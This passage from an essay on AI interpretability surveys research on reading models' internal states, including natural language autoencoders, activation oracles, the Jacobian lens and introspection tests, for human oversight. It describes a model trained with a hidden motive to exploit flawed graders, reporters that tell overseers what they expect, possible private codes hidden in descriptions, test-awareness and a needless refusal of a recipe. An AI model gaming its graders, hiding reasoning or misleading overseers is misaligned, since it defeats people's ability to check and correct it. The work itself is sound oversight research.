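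Some reports can be checked only much later, and only for groups. *Deep learning to estimate lung disease mortality from chest radiographs* describes a model that estimates a person's risk of dying from lung disease. Researchers can eventually check whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk die of lung disease, but no single patient's death or survival can show whether 20% was the right estimate for that patient. The study doesn't establish which parts of the image the estimate depends on, but it reports that high estimates tend to go with smoking and visible damage such as emphysema. This is some reassurance that the model has found signs of real disease.

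The hardest case is a scan that the model calls abnormal when the biopsy is normal and the patient stays well. The model may be wrong, or it may have detected a harmless difference that the microscope doesn't show. Here, "looks abnormal" means only that the scan resembles those the model was rewarded for calling abnormal during training. Repeating the scan would show whether the answer is stable, but a faulty model can be consistently wrong. A second model may agree because it shares the first one's weakness, since Ilyas and colleagues found that separately trained classifiers tend to pick up the same imperceptible features. Asking the model to explain itself may not help either, because the explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

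The engineer can check at least part of what the agent reports about Ashby. If crews inspect the insulators after 20 type-6 ripples and find damage 17 times, she can treat the term as a warning, even though she has never perceived a ripple. If inspections, meters and later faults revealed nothing that type-6 ripples had in common, the agent might be using an internal distinction for which people lack an adequate concept, not just the senses. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) call this a xeno-representation in *Xeno-Interpretability*.

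## Concepts for which people have no word

People can have a concept without having a word for it. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one. English speakers call both "blue", but they can see the difference and describe it. The engineer may be in a similar position with "type-6", which a sentence or two might be enough to explain. Or she may be unable to say what the ripples have in common, however many words she uses. Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may rely on distinctions of this second kind.

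### Identifying a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues define three sets. M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, such as whether a review is positive. X is whatever remains:

X = M − H

Xeno-representations are concepts in a model for which people have no word. A new combination of familiar ideas, such as a mermaid, does not qualify, because anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand it. A better candidate would be a pattern of activations that occurs with a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late step in a program that changes its result. People might call all of these "violated expectations", but the model might group them by something more specific that the phrase only approximates. All the examples that Pierucci and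 colleagues give, including this one, are hypothetical.

Researchers could look for a concept that people have no word for by separating identification from interpretation. They have identified a representation when they can locate it, detect it reliably, and alter it with stable effects, and they have interpreted it when they can say what it represents. The grid agent's developer might find a pattern of activations that appears before every use of "type-6" and still be unable to tell the engineer what makes a ripple type-6.

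A candidate has to meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined range of inputs.
2. Altering it changes the model's computation or behaviour in a specific, reproducible way, which an equally large random change does not.
3. Attempts to describe it in human terms give poor or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself is stable.

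Researchers should also find candidate concepts in one set of data and test them on another, because anyone who compares enough structures with enough outcomes will see some striking coincidences.

Ordinary experiments can establish the first two criteria. The third is much harder, because when people fail to describe a representation, the fault may be theirs. The Linear B tablets would have met a similar standard until Ventris deciphered them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that researchers might eventually understand a representation that once seemed alien, so a representation can belong to X temporarily.

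### Finding what one looks for

Nearly all the concepts that researchers have found inside language models are familiar ones, such as refusal, truth, sentiment and deception. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the question, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why we have seen no aliens in such a large universe. They suspect that the research methods are responsible. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from activations, needs examples that people have labelled. Network Dissection compares parts of a network with a fixed list of visual concepts. Even researchers who search without labels often judge the results by whether someone can give each feature a sensible name.

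This criticism is fair, because if researchers discard features they can't name, the ones they publish are little guide to how many unnameable ones there are. But a biased search is not evidence that unnameable features exist. Models learn mostly from human writing, and human categories help predict that writing, so an unbiased method would probably also find many features that people can name. A more informative study would collect features without using labels, rank them by how much they affect the model's behaviour, and count how many of the most influential ones people could not describe even after trying hard.

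### What the cardinality argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that some distinctions cannot be described. Suppose a model's internal state is a list of real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible states. A property, such as "the model is representing Paris", corresponds to the set of states that have it. Every description, whether in words, formulas or code, is a finite string of symbols, and one could in principle list all such strings, starting with the shortest. But Georg Cantor proved that an infinite collection of states has too many subsets for any list to include them all, so some properties have no description.

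The proof by Pierucci and colleagues is sound, but it applies equally to a thermostat. If temperature is a real number, there are sets of temperatures that nobody could describe, but the thermostat uses only the set below 19 degrees. Pierucci and colleagues agree that their proof does not show which properties a trained model uses.

A real network stores its activations with limited precision, so it has finitely many states, and any property could be described by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues reply that the list might be far too long for anyone to use. Fifty units that can each be on or off have 2^50 possible states, about a million billion. Recording whether each state has some arbitrary property would take about 140 terabytes.

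But the network can't store such a list either. If a later unit responds whenever a weighted sum of the 50 values exceeds a threshold, 51 numbers describe the property completely. More generally, a model's weights and the software that runs them are a finite description of everything it computes, so any distinction the model uses has a description. A person may still be unable to make sense of that description, as the engineer might if she read all 51 numbers. Counting properties doesn't show whether they correspond to anything she knows.

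### Do models converge on the same picture of the world?

AI systems might have few concepts that people have no word for if capable models organised the world in much the same way as one another and as people do. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same objects, so a model that learns from either might recover the same underlying structure.

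To test this, the researchers used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. If three of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten, the overlap would be 0.3. Better language models had a higher average overlap with vision models, even though most of the vision models had learned without text. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more.

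Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. Some of their evidence also involves people. Language models' representations of colours, learned from text, resemble the arrangement of colours in human perception. The researchers got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours appear together in photographs.

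Even so, the overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. That is still well above chance, since unrelated models would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that models can't fully converge if their data contain different information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. Longer, more detailed captions increased the overlap, as one would expect if missing information had lowered it. A system built for one narrow task might also find useful shortcuts that no general model shares, and the grid agent's way of sorting ripples could be one of them.

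*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity measures exaggerate how much models' representations converge. Some give unrelated models a positive score, which grows with the number of activations in a layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so larger models have more chances of a lucky match.

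To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times. They then gave each pair of models credit only for similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeded:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

If the observed score is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is about 0.17. Scores below the threshold become zero.

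Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction greatly weakened the trend in measures of overall geometry. On one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models increasingly agreed about which items were close together, but not about the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

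Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, place the measures in a hierarchy. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about agreement at the top, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a different worry, that the agreement may reflect a spurious correlation rather than genuine representation. For example, two classifiers that had both learned to associate wolves with snow would agree for the wrong reason.

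The remaining agreement is modest good news for overseers because it suggests that models don't each group things in an entirely private way. But these tests used pictures that people had captioned, so they can't show whether models agree about things nobody has described. Models may also share distinctions that people don't make, as the image classifiers in Ilyas and colleagues' study did.

### When a translation must exist

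The engineer can't tell from average similarity whether "type-6" in particular has a counterpart among her own concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that a counterpart must exist under certain conditions. A latent is something an observer infers to explain what she observes, such as the cause of a disturbance. Their theorem concerns two observers who predict the same observations equally well but may explain them with different latents.

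Suppose each disturbance on the grid has one of two causes, a loose insulator or a gust at a wind farm. There are 200 sensors west of Ashby and 200 east of it. If an insulator is loose, each sensor has a 90% chance of registering a slow ripple. If the cause is a gust, the chance is 10%. The engineer's latent, the cause, meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The cause accounts for the whole connection between west and east. Once she knows it, the western readings tell her nothing more about the eastern ones:

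P(west and east | cause) = P(west | cause) × P(east | cause)

- **Redundancy.** She could work out the cause from either side alone. If most of the 200 western sensors register a slow ripple, an insulator is loose, and the chance that the majority is misleading is far below one in a billion billion.

A latent that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is called natural.

Suppose the agent has no concept of a cause but sorts disturbances into four types, which also account for the whole connection between the western and eastern readings. All disturbances of the same type must then have the same cause. If type-6 included some disturbances with one cause and some with the other, the western readings within type-6 would reveal the cause and so help to predict the eastern readings. That is impossible, because the types already account for the whole connection. The engineer could therefore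 translate the agent's types into causes with a table of four rows.

Translating in the other direction requires the agent's types to be redundant too. Suppose the agent divides the loose-insulator ripples into type-5 and type-6 according to the reading of one eastern sensor. Nobody could recover this division from the western readings or from knowing the cause of the ripples. Wentworth and Lorell show that no weaker conditions guarantee a translation without further assumptions, and that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

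The developer could test for redundancy by hiding half the sensors from the agent, then the other half. If the agent identified the same ripples as type-6 each time, anyone whose own concepts fully explained the connection between the two halves could in principle define "type-6" in terms of those concepts, although the definition could be a table with a million rows. The engineer's concepts may not explain the connection, however. The theorem assumes that both observers make the same predictions, and she has never tried to predict 400 sensors at once. If the agent has found a connection that she can't explain, the theorem doesn't guarantee that she can define "type-6".

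### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If the engineer's concepts aren't enough, someone might be able to teach her a new one. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with chess. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. It plays better than any person. To choose a move, it explores many possible continuations and picks the most promising. The researchers looked for concepts as follows:

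1. They collected positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, so as to find ideas that it had learned late in training.
2. They compared its activations along the continuation it chose with those along worse ones it had considered. They looked for a weighted sum of the activations that was consistently higher, or consistently lower, along the chosen continuation, and that used as few activations as possible. Each such sum was a candidate concept.
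3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each candidate and tested it on new positions. This filter for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's activations in its own games than from its activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Of every 1,000 candidate concepts, about 17 or 18 would remain. The last step tests novelty imperfectly because it used AlphaZero's activations as a proxy for what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

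Four grandmasters, each rated above 2600, then solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, but no verbal explanation. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
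| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles before and 12 after for each of the first three players, and 16 before and 16 after for the fourth, who improved by one puzzle. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on unrelated positions. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

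One player solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In an example from the lesson, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it. The pawn's new position weakens the opposing king's defence, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle for this concept before the lesson, but missed it in another afterwards.

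Schut and colleagues could explain both concepts in ordinary chess terms. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it considers relevant to a position, since nobody taught it the usual rules of thumb. If so, its concepts are more like mermaids, which combine familiar parts, than like xeno-representations. The study is fairly good evidence that experts can learn some unfamiliar concepts from examples. It is much weaker evidence about concepts in general, because the researchers had already removed the ones their student network could not learn.

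The engineer could try the same method by sorting some ripples, studying the agent's answers, and then sorting 12 new ripples, half of them type-6. Someone guessing at random would get ten or more right about 2% of the time. A colleague could practise without seeing the agent's answers, to provide the comparison that the chess study lacked.

### New words for people and machines

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people and machines should share new words, or neologisms, for concepts that only one side has. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words might do, but argue that a concept is easier to use once it has a name. They ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Without the word, it would also be hard to form "houseboat". They add that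 a new word discourages people from assuming too much. For example, OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A made-up name would have reminded researchers that the machine's concept might differ from theirs.

They train a new word in three steps:

1. They add a token to the model's vocabulary, with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model.
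2. They write prompts that use the new word in ordinary sentences, and pair each with two responses, only one of which fits the intended meaning.
3. They adjust the embedding to make the model favour the fitting response. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

Researchers used a new word to teach Gemma, a Google model, the human concept of variety. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

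Overseers also need words that convey a model's concepts to people. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own responses to each instruction, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for responses that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when they asked for responses that were "extremely not" this word. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and it had often given refusals its lowest scores. People could therefore learn something about the model's idea of a good response by trying out the word. But the experiment started from a human concept, quality, so it didn't test whether a word can convey a concept that people lack.

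In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), the same three researchers and Oyvind Tafjord asked models to explain the new words. A model described a word trained on incorrect answers as meaning, in part, a lack of complete or coherent answers. The researchers checked such explanations by putting them into prompts in place of the new words and measuring whether the model behaved the same way.

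A model can pass this test with an explanation that makes little sense to people. One model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on short answers, and asking it for "a lack answer" made its answers shorter. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. If the grid agent explained "type-6" and then sorted ripples correctly using its own explanation, the engineer would know only that the explanation worked for the agent. To find out whether it worked for people, she would have to use it to sort new ripples herself.

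## Translating internal states into words

When the engineer asks the grid agent what "type-6" means, she gets the agent's own account. A perfect tool for turning activations into sentences could show her what the agent had represented at 03:12, even if the agent never wrote it down. But she would need some way to tell whether the tool's output described the activations or was just a plausible guess.

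### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the video looks just as good. The system would still somehow have to take the swap into account to predict the video accurately.

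Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can reliably train it only on cases where they know the answer. Training might produce either of two reporters:

- **A direct translator** converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and checks whether it is on the pedestal.
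- **A human simulator** uses the internal state only to work out what the video will show. It then gives the answer a person would give after watching.

| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes |

Training uses cases like the first two, because people can't label the third reliably. If every label is correct, both reporters match all of them and get the same score. If people make mistakes, the simulator scores higher. For example, if people label 1,000 cases and overlook a fake in ten of them, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990.

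Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator, but this is hard to rule out. *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is real or a perfect fake. A reporter could earn this reward without becoming more accurate by using the internal state as a source of random numbers, picking one of the situations that fit the video, and describing it.

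The grid operator could run into the same problem if it trained a reporter on past inspections. The reporter might learn to output "The insulators are sound" whenever an engineer looking at the usual plots would think so. A direct translator would use equally clear English, so the engineer couldn't tell from the wording which kind of reporter she had.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

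Natural language autoencoders replace human judgements with a different test, which is whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

1. They record an activation from the original model at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
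2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, without the activation, and calculates what the activation was.
4. The loss is the squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

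The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. To give it a warm start, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists.

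The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to closer reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to use the descriptions better. A penalty limits how much the verbalizer's wording changes.

### Why 0.7 is not 70% of the meaning

The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

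fraction explained = 1 − (error of the reconstructions ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The formula weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much it matters, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that the description conveyed 70% of the activation's meaning. Suppose 70% of the variance in the grid agent's activations comes from a log's subject and style, and 1% comes from whether someone still has to inspect the insulators. A description that captured subject and style perfectly but left out the inspection would score 0.70, and adding the inspection would raise the score to only 0.71.

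The reconstructor can also supply information the description leaves out. If the description identifies the text as a switching log, the reconstructor can fill in much of what activations from switching logs have in common. Scores from different models are also hard to compare. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information the researchers expected.

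### From rhymes to hidden motives

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The autoencoder's description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description could have been a lucky guess, since rabbits are associated with carrots, so the researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

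The edit worked about half the time, and some of the results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". It might also have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment makes that explanation less convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that it would earn a reward for even ones, and it usually wrote an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model wrote odd numbers much more often. The edit changed the model's apparent view of the reward without mentioning any number. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

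The method has also helped to find a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but the autoencoder's descriptions had referred to Russian before the vodka came up. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model switched to it and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers suspected, and later found, training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because they led to a prediction that people could check in the training data, independently of the model.

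Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive, which was to earn high ratings from the flawed grading models used in training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the grading models supposedly favoured chocolate. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one.

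That is a clear improvement, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. When it could search the part of the training data that described the biases, it did well without the autoencoder, and adding the autoencoder didn't help. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often produced descriptions that included particular biases but not the grading models that connected them. An overseer who looks at the wrong layer could therefore get a fluent description that lacks the fact she needs.

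### False details

The descriptions often contain mistakes. One description of the couplet, for example, quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in each description and compare them with the text the model had read. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training.

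The descriptions were right more often about the subject of a text than about names or quotations. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be a good test of individual claims. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to confirm those themes by other methods.

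All these checks concern what the model had read. The engineer would more often want to know what the agent concluded or intended, and there is no text to check such a claim against. Researchers can instead change the conditions and see whether the descriptions change as they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with descriptions of whether a model suspects it is being tested. They strengthened or weakened an internal pattern associated with being tested, and rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often when the pattern was stronger and less often when it was weaker. Rewriting the questions also tended to reduce mentions of testing, though several of those differences were small enough to be noise.

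The descriptions therefore seem to track the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but only roughly. They mentioned this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark, but that does not mean the model thought there was a 26% chance of a test. In another evaluation, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions mentioned the suspicion. The researchers had applied the autoencoder to only 50 tokens of each long response and may have missed the relevant passages.

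### What keeps the text readable and true

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. The verbalizer and reconstructor could learn a private code in which a misplaced comma meant "inspect the insulators". The descriptions could even be gibberish, as long as the reconstructor could turn them back into the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the warm start makes the verbalizer begin with ordinary English, and the penalty on changes in wording helps keep it there. Some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text, even as the reconstructions improved. To look for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes would have broken a code that relied on exact words or their order, but the reconstructions became only slightly worse. The writing did get worse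 during training, and the researchers think that enough further training would probably lead to a private code.

This answers the readability question well, at least for the models they tested. It is less convincing on truth, because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The warm start could encourage this, since Opus 4.5 wrote the lists from the text, without seeing any activations. The verbalizer therefore first learned to write what an informed reader would expect a model to be thinking, which is uncomfortably close to Christiano and colleagues' human simulator. Reinforcement learning corrects a plausible falsehood only if the falsehood makes the reconstruction worse.

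### Asking questions and naming features

Activation oracles answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. The engineer might ask one, "Does the agent expect someone to inspect the insulators?" Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers. For example, they tell a model to make its next reply a paradox about quantum mechanics, record an activation before it replies, and train the oracle to answer questions about how the model will engage the user. They know the right answers because they gave the instruction.

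This makes an oracle more convenient than an autoencoder when the engineer knows what to ask. But researchers can train it only on questions whose answers they know, and have to hope that it will also be accurate on the rest, as with the reporter in the vault. A question can also prompt a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An autoencoder's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian, though the oracle's answer is quicker to read.

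Sparse autoencoders don't produce sentences at all. They approximate each activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from a large learned collection:

activation ≈ 3.1 × feature 204 + 1.7 × feature 9,318 + …

A person or another AI model then has to read the texts in which feature 204 is strongest and label it, for example as "electrical faults". The calculation is simple, which leaves less room for invented content than a verbalizer does. But the label may be wrong or too broad, and a feature that people have no word for may not get a useful label. In the audit of the model with the hidden motive, sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but did not reliably help the auditor find the motive.

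Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) says that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other details irrelevant to safety. In a preliminary study, researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before looking for features. When a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95, the ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% of the time using the ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words.

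The engineer would also struggle to keep up with a natural language autoencoder, which writes about 500 tokens for every activation. To describe 1,000 tokens of the agent's text at one layer, it would write half a million tokens, which would take her about 26 hours to read.

### The part of a model that it can put into words

A cheaper method produces lists of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, looks for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers calculated how a small change to an activation at one layer would affect the last layer at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts, so that effects peculiar to one text would largely cancel out. The average is a table of numbers called a Jacobian,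 after which they named the method the Jacobian lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, it works like this:

word scores = U × J × activation

Here J is the average Jacobian for the layer, and U is the table the model already uses to convert its last layer into a score for each token. The words with the highest scores describe the activation, and they need not appear in the model's answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" is among the highest-scoring words partway through the model's layers, although the model only writes "8". When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model wrote "6".

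The patterns found in this way make up what the researchers call the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 of them are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. But this small part has a large effect on what a model reports. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the model's choice for another item, using either the part of each concept's pattern inside the J-space or the part outside it, adjusted to equal strength:

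| Part of the pattern swapped | Median share of the pattern's variance | New item among the model's five most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% of trials |
| Outside the J-space | About 93% | 5% of trials |

The method looks for patterns that affect words, so it was bound to find some link with reporting. The small effect of the much larger remainder is more informative. It is also a practical reason to be wary when 70% of the variance is explained, since the other 30% could easily contain everything the model could have reported.

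A model can use information without being able to report it. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers suggest that well-practised tasks like this one largely bypass the J-space.

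The grid agent may have sorted so many ripples that it now sorts them in the same automatic way. If so, it could use a feature of the ripple without reporting it, and an omission would be poor evidence that the feature played no part. Asking about the ripple could also change what the agent represents. When a model predicted the next word of a passage, it correctly wrote an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in its J-space only when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next. An accurate answer in the morning might therefore reflect a state that the engineer's question produced, not the one that led the agent to move load at 03:12.

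The lens has entries only for single tokens, so it splits many longer terms and is likely to miss a concept that people have no word for. It also gives a list without grammar, so "crew", "insulator" and "wait" could mean that the crew should wait or that the insulator can wait. Some lists made no sense to the researchers, and they found almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers. They don't know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could report or whether the lens fails to detect what is there.

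### Whether models can report their own states

The simplest way to translate a model's internal state into words would be to ask the model, but a model trained on human writing can produce convincing accounts of inner states whether or not it has any access to its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addresses this problem by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's activations, then asking the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Because he chose the concept, he can tell whether the answer is right.

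According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms when nothing had been injected. A positive report in this test is therefore good evidence, but silence tells an overseer very little. If researchers inject a concept in half the trials and the model reports nothing, the chance that they injected one falls only from 50% to about 44%:

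(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

Later studies disagree about how much of this counts as introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept into small open models also made them more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, by enough to explain all their apparent detections. The paper allows that much larger models such as Opus 4 may not have this problem. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept during an earlier turn, removed it, and then asked about it. Answers to unrelated questions shifted less than answers about the injection, so a general tendency to say "yes" can't account for the whole effect. But the sign of detection was hidden, so an ordinary test of the model's answers could miss it.

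Models may also detect that something has changed without being able to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test on large open models and found that they could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. They tended to guess common, concrete words instead. Similarly, when the Jacobian lens study inserted a claim to have detected a thought into Sonnet 4.5's response, without injecting anything, the model's most likely guess was "elephant". If the grid agent reports that something about a ripple was unusual, it may be right that there was an anomaly but misidentify it.

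A correct report might not come from introspection either. In what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, the intervention leads to an accurate report without going through the internal state in question. For example, an injected pattern for "lightning" could simply make the word "lightning" more likely. The Jacobian lens study offers some evidence against this simple version. Its researchers injected the pattern while Claude was reading the question, and "lightning" became likely only where the answer had to name the thought, not at every word before it.

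Training can make such reports much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name the concept 71.2% of the time, using concepts not in the training data. The trained models raised no false alarms, but the training also made them worse at refusing harmful requests. These results suggest that models have more access to their states than they normally show. They don't show that models would be as accurate about states that arise in ordinary work, where no one can check the answers against a list of injected concepts.

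*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a case in which an engineer who relied on a model's own reports would have missed an internal state. Researchers injected a pattern associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour. They could still detect the pattern in the activations at the point where the model formed its answer, and could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model hardly ever reported the pattern more often than in matched control conditions, even when asked while it was present. The largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

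## Using AI systems to read other systems' records

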